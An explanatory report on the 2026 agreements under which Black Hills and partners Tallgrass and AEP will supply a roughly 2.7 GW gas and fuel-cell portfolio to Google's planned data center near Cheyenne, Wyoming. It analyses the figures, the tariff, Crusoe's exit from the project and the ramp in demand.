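# The Black Hills Power Agreement for Google's Data Center in Cheyenne, Wyoming

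## What was signed, and by whom

On October 6, 2026, Black Hills Corp., a utility company in Rapid City, South Dakota, announced agreements to supply electricity to a data center that Google plans to build near Cheyenne, Wyoming. The agreements run through 2048. According to Enerdata's *Black Hills signs deal with Google to supply 2.7 GW of power* (2026), which summarizes the company's release, the project will require a resource portfolio of about 2.7 gigawatts (GW), and its power demand will rise between 2027 and 2030. A resource portfolio is all the generation and other supply that a utility and its partners assemble to serve a customer, including backup, so the data center itself will draw less than 2.7 GW.

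The site is eight miles south of Cheyenne in the Switchgrass Industrial Park, surrounded by farmland and a solar field (McCollum (2026), *Google promises to replenish local watershed at open house in Cheyenne*). Google calls the campus Project Tembo. The local utility is Cheyenne Light, Fuel and Power (Cheyenne Light), a Black Hills subsidiary. The most its customers have ever drawn at one moment is 439 megawatts (MW; 1,000 MW make 1 GW), according to Howland (2026), in *Bright Horizon utility lands Microsoft data center deals amid Wyoming buildout*. Google's portfolio is about six times that. In slides from July, a Black Hills manager put the peak at around 300 MW (Schlachter (2026), *Demand and Distributed Energy Market Integration*), which would make Google's portfolio about nine times the peak. Howland's figure is safer to use because it is more recent and describes a record.

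The start date is unclear. In June, Black Hills Corp. (2026) told investors that the project was on track to begin service in early 2028, but the October terms have demand rising from 2027. Black Hills may have moved the start date up, or the first deliveries may be small amounts for construction and testing.

### The numbers, and which ones to keep apart

Black Hills also plans to spend $1.8 billion on new gas-fired generation to support the data center, Pattanaik (2026) reported the next day in *Black Hills to invest $1.8bn in gas power for Google data centre*. *Energy Stock Black Hills Corp. (NYSE: BKH) Soars on Google Data Center Deal* (Investorideas Newswire, 2026) gave the same sum and 2048 end date.

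In its June update, Black Hills described the project as a 1.8-gigawatt data center, referring to the electric load it expected to serve. That figure is unrelated to the $1.8 billion. Dividing the dollars by the watts does not give a meaningful price, because Black Hills is paying for only part of the generation.

On November 5, Google announced its first Wyoming data center and put the investment at $17 billion (Walter, 2026, *Investing in Wyoming's infrastructure, energy and workforce*). Telecompaper's *Google plans first data centre in Wyoming with carbon capture system* attributes the $17 billion to a project that Google is carrying out with several partners, including Black Hills. It is therefore unclear whether Black Hills' $1.8 billion is part of the $17 billion or additional to it, so adding the two figures could count the same money twice.

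The other number, 702 MW, is the size of the data center according to MATR's *Google Commits $17 Billion to Wyoming Data Center Expansion* (2026), a short digest of a local news story. Telecompaper gives it as the size of a fuel cell plant that will supply the site. Telecompaper's reading fits better with everything Black Hills has announced, since a 702-MW data center would hardly need a 2.7-GW portfolio. ServerNews' Russian-language article *Google призналась, что стоит за проектом гигаваттного ИИ ЦОД в Вайоминге* (2026), published in July, contains the opposite error, giving the portfolio's 2.7 GW as the data center's load.

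| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 GW | Total resource portfolio for the project, backup included | Enerdata |
| 1.8 GW | The data center's load, as Black Hills presented the project in June | Black Hills Corp. |
| 702 MW | The fuel cell plant that will supply part of the power | Telecompaper |
| 439 MW | The highest load Cheyenne Light has ever served | Howland |
| $1.8 billion | Black Hills' planned spending on gas-fired generation | Pattanaik |
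| $17 billion | The investment in Wyoming that Google announced | Walter |

### Published terms and missing ones

The public terms are the parties, the end date, the size of the portfolio, the years of the ramp and Black Hills' investment. Enerdata's summary includes no price, minimum payment or termination clause. Those terms largely determine how much a contract like this is worth to each party.

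A minimum payment requires a customer to pay for some share of the power it reserved, even if it never uses it. This protects a utility that has built plants for a data center that then fills slowly or stays half empty. Termination terms set what the customer owes if it leaves early. A gas plant lasts for decades, so if the customer leaves after five years without paying for the rest of the plant, the utility's shareholders or its other customers bear the loss.

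Google publicly pledged to pay for all its own energy, according to Telecompaper, and MATR reports that the pledge also covers the infrastructure that the project's growth requires. A pledge in an announcement is weaker than a contract clause, though. How much "all its own energy" covers depends on how the parties count the cost of backup plants, shared power lines and idle capacity.

The plural "agreements" probably reflects how Black Hills deals with customers of this size. Cowboy State Daily's *How Black Hills Energy Is Preparing For Surge Of Power-Hungry Wyoming Data Centers* (2026) describes the utility negotiating each request and reaching several separate agreements with the customer.

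### The parties

Google is the customer. In its June update, Black Hills still called Google only "the hyperscaler customer", using the industry's term for the few companies that run data centers on the largest scale. By then Black Hills was dealing with Google directly because the developer, Crusoe, had left the project. Bleizeffer (2026) reports in *Google commits to spending $17B on AI data centers in Wyoming* that in November Google also promised to capture carbon dioxide emissions and limit the strain on local water.

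Black Hills Corp. is the parent company on the supply side. It serves 1.37 million electricity and natural gas customers in eight states, according to *Black Hills Corp.'s South Dakota and Wyoming electric utility subsidiaries join Western...* from the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs California's grid and a power market across the West. Its corporate identity may change early in the contract because it has been seeking to merge with NorthWestern Energy Group, another utility company. Nebraska became the first state to approve the merger in May, according to the Nebraska Public Service Commission's *PSC Approves Natural Gas Merger, Sets Customer Protections* (2026). Montana, South Dakota and federal authorities had yet to decide at that point. By late November, Howland was calling Cheyenne Light a "Bright Horizon utility", presumably after the merged company's name.

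Cheyenne Light, the subsidiary that supplies electricity in Cheyenne, trades as Black Hills Energy. It shares that name with a sister utility, Black Hills Power, and the name appears in local news far more often than "Cheyenne Light". Cheyenne Light has served data centers for more than ten years, beginning with Microsoft, and MATR counts ten in operation around Cheyenne. Other large customers besides Google are on the way. Howland reports new deals with Microsoft, a near-term pipeline of data center projects totaling 3 GW, and another 2.5 GW of "emerging opportunities". A utility's pipeline usually includes projects that never get built, so these totals deserve less weight than a signed agreement.

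Tallgrass is an energy infrastructure company whose older business is pipelines. According to MATR, it is preparing a site of about one square mile for the data center's first phase. Tallgrass also owns and is developing the Cheyenne Power Hub, the generation site next to the campus.

American Electric Power (AEP), of Columbus, Ohio, is one of the largest utility companies in the United States. Its utilities serve customers in the Midwest and South, but not in Wyoming. AEP's role in this project is to build the 702-MW fuel cell plant, which turns natural gas into electricity by a chemical reaction, without burning it. Google also names Related Digital, a data center developer, as a partner.

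Two public bodies regulate such an arrangement. The Wyoming Public Service Commission oversees Cheyenne Light's prices and terms for its customers. In 2016 it approved Large Power Contract Service (LPCS), the utility's tariff, or set of prices and rules, for very large customers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees sales of power to companies that resell it and the use of high-voltage lines that carry power across state borders.

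### Power, energy, load and capacity

Power is the rate at which electricity is used, and energy is the total used over a period. A machine that draws 1 GW for one hour uses one gigawatt-hour. A 1.8-GW load running at full power for all 8,760 hours of a year would use about 15,800 gigawatt-hours. An American home uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, so the load would use as much electricity as about 1.5 million homes. Wyoming has fewer than 600,000 people. Actual use would be lower, because no data center runs at its maximum every hour.

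Load is the power that customers draw at a given moment, and capacity is the most that a plant can deliver. Grids store little electricity, so operators have to match supply to load from second to second. A utility must therefore own or contract for enough capacity to meet the highest load of the year, plus a reserve. For example, four 25 MW plants can meet a load of 100 MW if all four are running. But turbines need maintenance and sometimes break down, so a careful planner adds a fifth plant, which brings capacity to 125 MW even though customers will never use that much. Wind and solar widen the gap between capacity and load, because a solar farm can reach its full capacity only in strong sun.

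### How a regulated utility makes its money

A town needs only one set of power lines, so American states have long allowed one company to serve each area as a monopoly and have had a commission set its prices. The commission starts from what it costs to provide the service:

revenue the utility may collect = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate base × allowed rate of return)

The rate base is the utility's own investment in plants, lines and other equipment, minus the depreciation customers have already paid for. If a utility has a rate base of $1 billion, an allowed return of 7% and other costs of $200 million a year, it may collect $270 million a year. If it sells 3 billion kilowatt-hours in that year, the average price is 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. Part of the $70 million return pays interest on the utility's debt. If loans at 5% fund half the rate base, interest is $25 million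 and shareholders get $45 million, a 9% return on their half.

Fuel usually passes through to customers at cost, so a utility of this kind earns little or nothing extra by selling more electricity from its existing plants. It earns more when it invests more and the commission agrees to count the investment. This is why a customer the size of Google appeals to a company like Black Hills, whose planned $1.8 billion investment is large for a utility group of its size.

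Large data centers have raised concerns across states about what regulators call cost shifting. If a utility builds for one customer and spreads the bill over everyone, households pay for equipment they did not need. The LPCS tariff addresses part of this problem. Black Hills Energy (2024) told Wyoming legislators in a briefing that customers on the tariff pay for the additional substations and line upgrades their own facilities require, and for their share of the use of the common transmission system.

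### Retail and wholesale

The state regulates retail sales of electricity, which are made to the person or company that will use it, while FERC regulates wholesale sales, which are made to a company that will resell it. The same electricity can be sold at wholesale and then at retail. Schlachter's slides list three sources from which Black Hills supplies data centers: energy from the market, resources under contract, and plants that the utility owns. The utility buys power from the first two at wholesale and generates the rest itself, and the data center pays for the whole mix at retail. If a customer instead draws directly on a generator at its own site, without buying that power from the utility, the supply is "behind the meter".

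Cheyenne Light has access to one large wholesale market, the Western Energy Imbalance Market, in which it participates together with Black Hills Power. CAISO runs the market, and utilities across 12 states use it to trade surpluses and shortfalls in real time, which makes small mismatches between supply and demand cheaper to cover. Participants still need their own supply portfolios because they must show before each hour that they can meet their own load.

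The LPCS tariff goes further for the largest customers. According to Cowboy State Daily, a data center should in practice build or contract for its own on-site dispatchable power, which an operator can turn up or down at will. That power then becomes part of the wider grid. Black Hills told the legislators that the supply could also include renewable sources and batteries, which the company could own or buy from others under contracts backed by physical resources.

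### Why AI data centers draw so much power, so steadily

An AI data center consists mostly of specialized chips, and a current high-end chip draws about a kilowatt. Memory, networking and cooling add to that. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts for each chip with its share of everything else, 1.8 GW would run about a million of them. (This is arithmetic to convey the scale, not a number from Google.)

The chips also run around the clock. Training a large model occupies thousands of them together for weeks or months. Demand from users varies with the time of day, but an operator can fill the quiet hours with other jobs. A $30,000 chip that draws 1.5 kilowatts uses about 13,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $800 at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. The chip loses far more than that in value every year whether it runs or not, so switching it off to save electricity makes little sense.

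Households use the most electricity in the early evening and little at night, so a utility that serves them has plants standing idle for much of the day. A data center's load, by contrast, stays high at three in the morning in January, when there is no sun and may be no wind. That favors sources that can run at any hour, such as gas plants and fuel cells, or a great deal of storage.

A data center's load can be steady over a day and still vary from one second to the next. During a training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results, which can make the load repeatedly rise and fall by a large fraction. Batteries or other equipment on the site have to absorb those swings before they reach the grid. The electricity used for cooling also varies, but more slowly. Google intends to cool the Cheyenne data center with air to save local water, and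 air cooling generally uses more electricity than evaporative cooling, especially on hot afternoons.

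## How the project passed from Crusoe to Google

Google took over a project that Crusoe and Tallgrass had started. Crusoe, a Denver company that builds data centers for AI, announced the partnership on July 24, 2025 (Crusoe, 2025). The two companies planned a 1.8-GW campus that could eventually grow to 10 GW, but they gave no date for the larger figure. Crusoe would construct the buildings and find a customer for them. Tallgrass, which already had pipelines and water in the area, would supply the power, mostly from natural gas.

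Crusoe was a young company for a job of this size. It started in 2018 by using surplus gas from oil fields to mine Bitcoin, and only later turned to AI campuses, according to *Crusoe Pushed Aside at Wyoming AI Project After Google Concerns* (Torrence, Lim and colleagues, Bloomberg, 2026). Its best-known site is in Abilene, Texas, where it builds for Oracle and OpenAI.

The Wyoming campus had no confirmed customer. In a July 2025 Associated Press story on MarketBeat, a Crusoe spokesperson said the company was not ready to announce its tenant. According to Torrence and colleagues, Crusoe had sounded out Oracle, which doubted the site's power plan. By August, while raising money at a $10 billion valuation, Crusoe was telling investors that Google was considering a deal like the one it had made for a Crusoe campus near Amarillo, Texas. One idea was for a neocloud, a company that rents out AI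 computing capacity, to lease space in Wyoming with Google's backing, which would have eased the strain on Google's balance sheet.

Local approval came quickly anyway. In August 2025 the chairman of the county commission met both developers and the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency to discuss the project, according to Laramie County (2025). The county rezoned the land in October, and in December a Tallgrass subsidiary bought it from the ranchers who had held it since 1965, according to a 2026 profile of the campus in Measured AI, a newsletter on data center infrastructure. The profile draws on county, state and federal filings. On January 6, 2026, the commissioners unanimously approved two site plans, one for the data center and one for the power plant beside it, according to Gizmodo's *Wyoming Just Greenlit America’s Largest Data Center Project*.

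Reports differed on the size of the approved project. Inside Climate News' *Wyoming County Approves Construction of What Could Become the Largest Data Center* gave it as 1.8 GW, while Jean (2026), in *Huge Cheyenne Data Center Grows To 2.7 Gigawatts*, gave it as up to 2.7 GW. New Project Media's *Crusoe, Tallgrass receive Laramie County, WY approvals* put the cost at more than $40 billion for the data center and more than $7 billion for the power plant.

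At this point Tallgrass owned the land and the planned power plant, and a Crusoe subsidiary held the county's approval for the data center. Crusoe could therefore leave the project without taking the site or its power supply.

### Three days in June

On June 9, 2026, Crusoe (2026) announced that it had contracts for 4.9 GW of AI infrastructure. It counted four data center campuses in Texas and one in Missouri. The same day, it said it had "paused its development activities" in Wyoming at its customer's request, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crusoe Touts 5 Gigawatts of Data Centers, Pauses Wyoming Site* (2026). The next morning, Black Hills Corp. denied that the project had paused. The company said that Crusoe was no longer the development partner and that Black Hills was working directly with the customer.

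Both statements can be literally true, although they sound contradictory. Crusoe spoke only of its own work and did not mention that the others were continuing without it. Measured AI found that the builder's stormwater permit for the data center had ended on June 8 without a replacement, which is consistent with Crusoe having stopped work. Work continued on the power side. Jean (2026) reports in *Partner Pulling Out Doesn’t Slow Huge 2.7GW Cheyenne Project Jade Data Center* that Tallgrass officials said they had never stopped and that earthmoving had begun. Construction of the substation that will link the campus to Black Hills' grid started on June 10, the day of the denial.

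On June 11, Torrence and colleagues reported in Bloomberg that, according to unnamed people, Google had raised concerns about the costs and timetable under Crusoe, and Crusoe was under pressure to leave. Crusoe's spokesperson said it had been in exclusive talks with a potential customer but had no signed agreement. It had obtained the local approvals and done some site preparation before stopping work. A person familiar with Crusoe's business said that its budget was within the customer's range and that the two sides had been in touch as recently as June 8.

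Google declined to comment, so the complaint about cost rests on anonymous sources, and someone close to Crusoe disputes it. The complaint about the timetable is better supported. In February, Black Hills' management expected first service in the first quarter of 2027, according to Measured AI, but by June the target was early 2028, about a year later. It is less clear that Crusoe caused the delay, since the slowest part of the project is the power plant, which is Tallgrass's responsibility.

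Crusoe's record in Abilene may also have counted against it. Torrence and colleagues report that winter weather had put buildings there out of service for days and that Crusoe had trouble running the site's gas generators. Oracle, the customer at that site, nonetheless told them that Crusoe "remains a strong and reliable partner".

Crusoe had probably left well before June. According to Jean, Tallgrass dated the exit to "roughly two months ago" in one place and to early in the year in another. On May 14 the county's planning director told a hearing that the county had met with Google the week before. In August, Black Hills' chief executive, Linn Evans, told investors that Crusoe's exit had not affected the negotiations, because the utility had tried to deal with the end user "from essentially day 1". A large payment in the spring supports this account.

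### The generation reservation agreement

On April 22, 2026, seven weeks before Crusoe's announcement, Cheyenne Light signed a generation reservation agreement with a customer it did not name. Tallgrass says the client stayed the same after Crusoe left, and Measured AI identifies that client as Google.

The agreement deals with a timing problem. Makers of large gas turbines are booked years ahead, and to hold a place in the queue, a buyer pays a deposit and then milestone payments as the work proceeds. A utility that waits for a customer to sign a supply contract before ordering turbines may miss the customer's start date by years. If it orders first, it has to find hundreds of millions of dollars for a customer who may never sign.

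Under the agreement, Google advances cash to Cheyenne Light, which uses it to pay equipment suppliers as milestone payments fall due while the two companies negotiate their final supply contracts. Black Hills called this "a bridge agreement". If it matured without being renewed, Black Hills expected to repay Google from its credit line, short-term loans and sales of new shares.

That last provision limits how much protection the advances gave the utility. Black Hills Corp. described them as "refundable contributions in aid of construction". A utility ordinarily keeps such contributions, but a refundable one works more like a loan. Google's advances solved the utility's cash problem, but if the talks had failed, Black Hills could have owed Google the money while holding turbines, or places in a queue for them, that it no longer needed. It could perhaps have resold them, because they are scarce.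 Whether Google would have had to cover any loss is not public.

Black Hills disclosed $201 million in early May and confirmed "over $200 million" in its June statement. The balance had reached $285 million by June 30, and in July the parties raised the ceiling to $377 million and set a maturity date of August 31. The $285 million and $377 million figures come from Measured AI, which attributes the first to the company's balance sheet, where it is listed as a current liability (a debt due within a year).

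For comparison, the whole Black Hills group earned $169 million for its shareholders in the first half of 2026, and its main credit facility is $750 million, according to Black Hills Corp.'s *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to regulators. Repaying the maximum advance from that facility would have used half of it. The money reserved equipment for only part of the 1.8 GW load, as Evans confirmed when asked in August.

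The advances are still better evidence of Google's commitment than any announcement from that period. Carson Kearl, an analyst at the energy data company Enverus, told Jean that most developers like Crusoe with large announced projects have not publicly disclosed a tenant, in his view because they have none. He expects developers to cancel as many as 80% to 85% of the data center projects now under discussion, largely for lack of chips and other equipment. In Cheyenne, by contrast, the customer was already paying for generating equipment. Google was much more guarded in public, writing in an August 5 petition to Wyoming regulators only that it "is considering development of data center facilities" in the area.

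Black Hills announced the final agreements on October 6, five weeks after the advances were due to mature. The actual gap may have been shorter, since the data center directory Baxtel lists a September start for the large power contract on its page for the campus's first building, though it gives no day.

It is unclear what happened to the advances in October. Enerdata's summary of the agreements does not cover them, and according to Measured AI, the utility's published tariffs for large customers have no rule for refunding or converting such money. Black Hills may have repaid Google and financed the equipment itself, in which case the equipment can enter the rate base and earn a return. Or Google's cash may have become a permanent contribution, in which case Black Hills would normally earn nothing on the part Google paid for. The company's plan to invest $1.8 billion in gas-fired generation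 is only weak evidence of repayment, because the maximum advance equals about a fifth of that sum, and Black Hills could have kept it and still had a great deal to invest. The accounts for the end of 2026 should show whether the money was repaid or kept.

### A smaller campus under Google's name

In June, Bloomberg's sources expected Google to buy computing from the site, which would have left someone else owning the buildings. Google instead chose to own them, and in a site plan dated June 30 it described itself as "the developer and owner of the project", acting through a subsidiary named Jupiter Star Holdings. On July 8 the county told residents that Crusoe had withdrawn and that Project Jade was now Project Tembo. Baxtel reported the same subsidiary and the new building plan a week later. Tallgrass still owns the land under the campus.

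Google also cut the plan. These are the county's figures, as Measured AI quotes them:

| | Crusoe's plan | Google's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Data center buildings | 5 | 4 |
| Total floor area | 4.0 million sq ft | 3.08 million sq ft |
| Peak construction workforce | 5,000 | 2,500 |

The first column matches Jean's description of five buildings of up to 800,000 square feet each. In Google's plan, the four data center buildings account for 2.84 million square feet, and offices, logistics and network buildings make up the rest. The workforce figures don't include the people who will build the power plant.

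Google's buildings are smaller in total than those Crusoe planned, but Black Hills still described a 1.8-GW data center in August. That load works out to 450 watts per square foot of Crusoe's floor area and about 580 of Google's. Google may therefore intend to pack its equipment more tightly, although Crusoe may have allowed room for growth. Baxtel cites press reports that large-scale grading of the site could begin in late 2026 and that construction of the buildings will start in 2027. The county's planning director expects construction to continue until 2031.

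### What the $17 billion covers

Google announced its investment on November 5, two days after the US midterm elections. In those elections, 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centers went against the industry, according to Reuters' *Google plans $17 billion Wyoming data center amid rising threats of curbs* (2026).

It is unclear whether the $17 billion includes the partners' spending. Reuters and a brief Chinese wire item, CFi.CN's *谷歌将投资170亿美元 在怀俄明州建设其首个数据中心* (2026), report that Google itself is investing the money. The wire item adds that Google has signed binding agreements with the four partners.

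The partners' budgets suggest that Reuters is right. Tallgrass plans to spend more than $7 billion, and Black Hills $1.8 billion. AEP will put about $4 billion into the fuel cells, according to Baxtel's *Related Digital* page. If these sums do not overlap, they total at least $12.8 billion. Subtracting them from the $17 billion would leave $4.2 billion for four buildings, or about $2.3 million per megawatt of load. Data centers commonly cost around $10 million per megawatt, excluding chips. The full $17 billion is close to that, at about $9.4 million per megawatt.

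By the same reasoning, Google's $17 billion probably leaves out most of the computing equipment. A 1.8-GW campus could run roughly a million chips, which would cost $30 billion at $30,000 each. Google may instead be counting only a first phase. Either way, the two companies' totals may well count different things, so the drop from Crusoe's figure of more than $40 billion does not show that the project has shrunk by more than half.

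Related Digital's role is the least clear of the four. Its existing Cheyenne campus is a separate project on 115 acres in the east of the city. The first building there will serve CoreWeave, a neocloud, and the first phase costs $1.2 billion, according to Related Digital's *Cheyenne* page. Reuters lists the company among Google's partners but does not say what it will do. The other three have a role in supplying power, and Related Digital's business is developing data centers, so it will most likely manage construction of the buildings. Crusoe was originally going to do that work, but Google will now own the buildings.

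## What the 2.7 GW figure measures

The 2.7 GW in the October announcement is supply, not load. Enerdata's *Black Hills signs deal with Google to supply 2.7 GW* (2026) calls it a "total resource portfolio" and gives no figure for Google's contracted load.

The latest public figure for the load, 1.8 GW, predates the signing. In its first-quarter results in May, Black Hills Corp. (2026) said the generating equipment it had reserved was part of the "resource mix" for a 1.8-GW data center. The company still used that figure in August, after Google had scaled down the campus.

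Both numbers are also older than Google's contract. Reports of the county's approval in January disagreed about the project's size, probably because some gave the load and others the supply. If so, the two figures described the same project nine months before the signing, and the 2.7-GW portfolio is most likely still meant for a 1.8-GW load. Most of the arithmetic here depends on that assumption.

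### Why supply exceeds load

Cheyenne Light's LPCS tariff sets a minimum. Each customer on it must maintain capacity equal to at least 115% of its actual peak monthly load, from a list of resources that the tariff accepts. Generators that the utility builds for that one customer are on the list. For Google, the sums are:

- capacity the tariff requires: 1.8 GW × 1.15 = 2.07 GW
- announced portfolio relative to load: 2.7 GW ÷ 1.8 GW = 1.5

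So the rule accounts for 0.27 GW of the 0.9 GW by which supply exceeds load. The size of the machines explains most of the other 0.63 GW, even if the load is still 1.8 GW. The load may also have grown, since the rule would let a 2.7-GW portfolio serve up to 2.35 GW (2.7 ÷ 1.15).

A reserve of 15% suits a utility with many plants, where one breakdown removes a small share of the supply. The Cheyenne site will depend heavily on two large gas-fired units that can deliver about 580 MW each. Suppose the portfolio were only the required 2.07 GW and one of those units failed. The remaining 1.49 GW would leave the data center about 310 MW short. With 2.7 GW, the same failure leaves 2.12 GW, which covers the load with some to spare. If the second large unit were down for maintenance at that moment, 1.54 GW would remain, or 86% of the load. (This assumes that both units count toward the 2.7 GW, that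 each fails as a whole and that everything else is running.)

The grid could cover only part of such a loss. One of these units produces more power than all of Cheyenne Light's customers have ever used at once. Maintenance is also harder to schedule than at an ordinary utility. A utility can take plants out of service in spring and autumn, when its customers use less power, but a data center that runs around the clock has no season of low demand.

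Temporary units may also inflate the total. The state's July 2 air permit allows 42 turbines on the site and classes 24 of them as temporary. These are meant to supply the first buildings until the large units are ready, then help start those units and back them up. If the 2.7 GW includes the temporary turbines, the portfolio could shrink when they are removed. The figure may also include batteries, which store power generated elsewhere and can deliver it for a few hours.

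### What altitude does to the total

Manufacturers rate gas turbines for sea level and mild weather. The Cheyenne site is at about 6,200 feet, where air pressure is roughly a fifth lower. A turbine there takes in the same volume of air, but that air has less mass, so the turbine can burn less fuel and produces less power. The two large units have a combined rating of 1.33 GW under standard conditions and about 1.16 GW at the site, a loss of nearly 13%.

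Two plants of the same size on paper can therefore differ in what they deliver, and it matters which rating the 2.7 GW uses. The turbines in the July permit total 2.76 GW under standard conditions, which looks like a match. But that total leaves out the fuel cells, which also belong to the supply. Tallgrass has since applied to change the turbines, so there are two sets to compare:

| Turbines | Standard rating | Site rating | Standard rating plus 702 MW of fuel cells | Site rating plus 702 MW of fuel cells |
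|---|---|---|---|---|
| July permit | 2.76 GW | 2.20 GW | 3.46 GW | 2.90 GW |
| Proposed change | 2.58 GW | 1.83 GW | 3.28 GW | 2.53 GW |

The announced 2.7 GW falls between the two totals in the last column and well below those based on standard ratings, which suggests that it measures what the plants can deliver in Cheyenne. If so, the figure already accounts for the altitude. Altitude would then explain why the partners must buy more turbine capacity, as measured by standard ratings, but not why the portfolio exceeds the load. The comparison is rough because it assumes that the portfolio includes the temporary turbines and that Black Hills' own gas plants are among those in the table.

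### From gigawatts to yearly energy

The data center's annual electricity use depends on its load factor, which is its average load divided by its peak load, so it can't be calculated from the 2.7 GW or 1.8 GW figure alone. Google has not published a load factor for Cheyenne. Large data centers run steadily, so 70% and 90% are reasonable low and high cases.

| Assumed load factor | Average load | Energy per year |
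|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.26 GW | about 11,000 gigawatt-hours |
| 90% | 1.62 GW | about 14,200 gigawatt-hours |

Treating the 2.7 GW portfolio as constant consumption would give 23,700 gigawatt-hours a year (2.7 GW × 8,760 hours), which is two-thirds more than the high case and more than twice the low case.

Jean (2026), in *How Black Hills Energy Is Preparing For Surge*, writes that 2.7 GW is nearly three times what industry analysts have said Wyoming uses. That would put the state's average use at a little over 0.9 GW, or about 8,000 gigawatt-hours a year. Figures from the US Energy Information Administration are about twice as high. In recent years, customers in Wyoming have bought roughly 17,000 gigawatt-hours a year, an average of 1.9 GW. Mines, oil and gas fields and other industry use much of it.

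2.7 GW is about 1.4 times Wyoming's average electricity use, but that ratio compares the maximum output of a set of power plants with what customers actually consume. The data center itself would consume between 65% and 84% as much electricity as everyone in Wyoming buys now.

Jean cites the same federal agency for the total capacity of Wyoming's power plants, which could deliver 10.8 GW in the summer of 2024. The 2.7 GW capacity of Google's portfolio equals a quarter of that. Wyoming's plants can produce far more than the state needs because they export more than half of their electricity.

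### Next to Cheyenne Light and the largest AI data center

Howland reports that Cheyenne Light set its record peak of 439 MW in July 2026. Google's load is about four times that. The load is a fairer comparison than the portfolio, because the portfolio includes spare plants and a utility's peak does not. If Google's four buildings share the load equally, each will draw 450 MW, so the first building alone would need slightly more than the utility has ever delivered to all its customers at once.

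In May, Black Hills Corp. reported a new peak of 393 MW, and the July figure is 12% higher. The peak has risen by about 41% in three years, mostly because of data centers, which implies that it was around 312 MW in 2023. The 300 MW in Schlachter's slides may therefore be out of date.

Google's load is missing from Cheyenne Light's 2026 resource plan, which estimates how much capacity the utility's customers will need. The plan leaves out the capacity needs of LPCS customers because the utility settles those in a separate agreement with each one. It does forecast how much power these customers will draw, but only for those that had already signed. That forecast reaches only 650 MW in the early 2030s, so the plan omits most of the utility's expected growth.

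The largest AI data center operating in September 2026 was Colossus 2, with an estimated 946 MW of IT power, according to the research group Epoch AI. IT power is what the computing equipment draws. It excludes cooling and the losses in transformers and other electrical equipment, which a utility also has to supply. Because the 2.7 GW figure measures the capacity of backup plants and not IT power, the fact that it is almost three times 946 MW is little help in comparing the size of Google's campus with that of Colossus 2.

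A better estimate starts from the 1.8-GW load. If cooling and losses add 10% to 25% to what the computing equipment draws, the Cheyenne campus would have 1.44 to 1.64 GW of IT power, or 1.5 to 1.7 times as much as Colossus 2. This estimate assumes both those percentages and that 1.8 GW is the load of the whole campus, which is how a utility would normally quote it. Google will not reach that load for several years, and by then other data centers may have overtaken Colossus 2.

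### The 702 MW

A report from October, two weeks before Google's announcement, supports Telecompaper's reading that 702 MW is the size of the fuel cell plant rather than of the data center. 董's *晚一季度交电，客户损失上百亿美元！”AI缺电焦虑引爆业绩，“储能妖股”Bloom Energy Q3营收狂飙138%* covers the quarterly results of Bloom Energy, which makes the fuel cells. It reports that AEP is using up to 700 MW of Bloom's equipment in a form suited to carbon capture. The buyer, the size and the carbon capture all fit the plant in Cheyenne.

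The 115% rule supports the same conclusion, since it would require only about 810 MW of capacity for a 702-MW data center. The data center could still have a first phase of about 700 MW, but then the fuel cell plant's similar size would be a coincidence.

Earlier documents give other sizes for the fuel cells. A July filing with FERC put the installation at about 650 MW, and the air permit allows up to 900 MW. Both figures are consistent with 702 MW, because the permit sets a ceiling and the design was still changing in July.

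### The ramp from 2027 to 2030

Google does not need 1.8 GW on the first day. Its contractors have to finish each building, install the computing equipment and test the power and cooling systems before the load can rise. If the buildings open one at a time and draw 450 MW each, the load would climb in four steps:

| Buildings running | Load | Capacity required at 115% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 MW | about 520 MW |
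| 2 | 900 MW | about 1,040 MW |
| 3 | 1,350 MW | about 1,550 MW |
| 4 | 1,800 MW | 2,070 MW |

The equal steps are an assumption, and a real ramp would be smoother because Google can fill one building while it finishes the next. The last column rises with the load because the tariff refers to the customer's actual peak. Google therefore does not need the whole portfolio in place before the first building opens, and the partners can bring plants into service over several years. A late plant could still delay the next building.

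If the ramp starts at the end of 2027, it may begin only weeks before the early-2028 service date that Black Hills Corp. gave in June. The two dates can also refer to different stages of the project. Contractors usually test a new data center's electrical systems under heavy artificial load before any computing begins, and Black Hills could count that power as demand in 2027 while dating regular service from 2028.

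The October agreements are less likely to have brought regular service forward by much. Construction of Google's buildings is due to start only in 2027, and Tallgrass expects the workforce at its power plant to peak at 2,740 people in early 2028. The plant is unlikely to be finished by then, so the first deliveries will probably have to come from the temporary turbines, the fuel cells or the existing grid. Any load in 2027 should therefore be small.

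The end date of the ramp is also uncertain. The county's planning director expects construction to last until 2031, a year after demand is due to stop rising. Google may reach its contracted load before the last offices and other support buildings are complete, or the final data center building may open later than assumed in the agreements.

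## The turbines and fuel cells that will make the power

Three companies will own the plants that make power for Google's data center. Tallgrass is building gas turbines at the Cheyenne Power Hub, AEP is adding fuel cells on the same site, and Black Hills plans generation of its own. All of these plants will run on natural gas. Google will own batteries to store power.

The 2.7 GW has two parts, according to Williams (2026), in *AEP to Invest $4B in 702 MW Bloom Energy Fuel Cell Plant*. Black Hills will provide up to 590 MW of grid service and manage about 2.1 GW of "contracted resources", presumably plants that other companies own. Williams reports these terms secondhand for a trade site, so the split is less certain than the total. The parts do add up, though, and the plants of known size fit inside them:

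| Part of the portfolio | Owner | Capacity at the site |
|---|---|---|
| Two large combined-cycle units | Tallgrass | 1,160 MW |
| Fuel cells | AEP 92%, funds advised by Basalt Infrastructure Partners 8% | 702 MW |
| Remaining contracted resources | Probably Tallgrass | about 240 MW |
| Subtotal: contracted resources | | about 2,100 MW |
| Grid service | Black Hills | up to 590 MW |
| Total | | about 2,690 MW |

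The 240 MW is the 2.1 GW minus the capacity of the two plants above it. Williams does not say which machines will provide it. Tallgrass's smaller turbines are the most likely source, since their combined capacity is well above 240 MW, but the figure could also include batteries.

The two main plants together deliver 1,862 MW, just above the data center's expected load of 1.8 GW. Once they are running, the remaining capacity of about 830 MW is reserve. The 590 MW of grid service is close to the output of one large Tallgrass unit (580 MW), so the parties may have chosen that amount to cover the failure of one unit. Cheyenne Light's existing system could not cover such a failure, which would explain why Black Hills needs new plants.

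### Tallgrass's two large units

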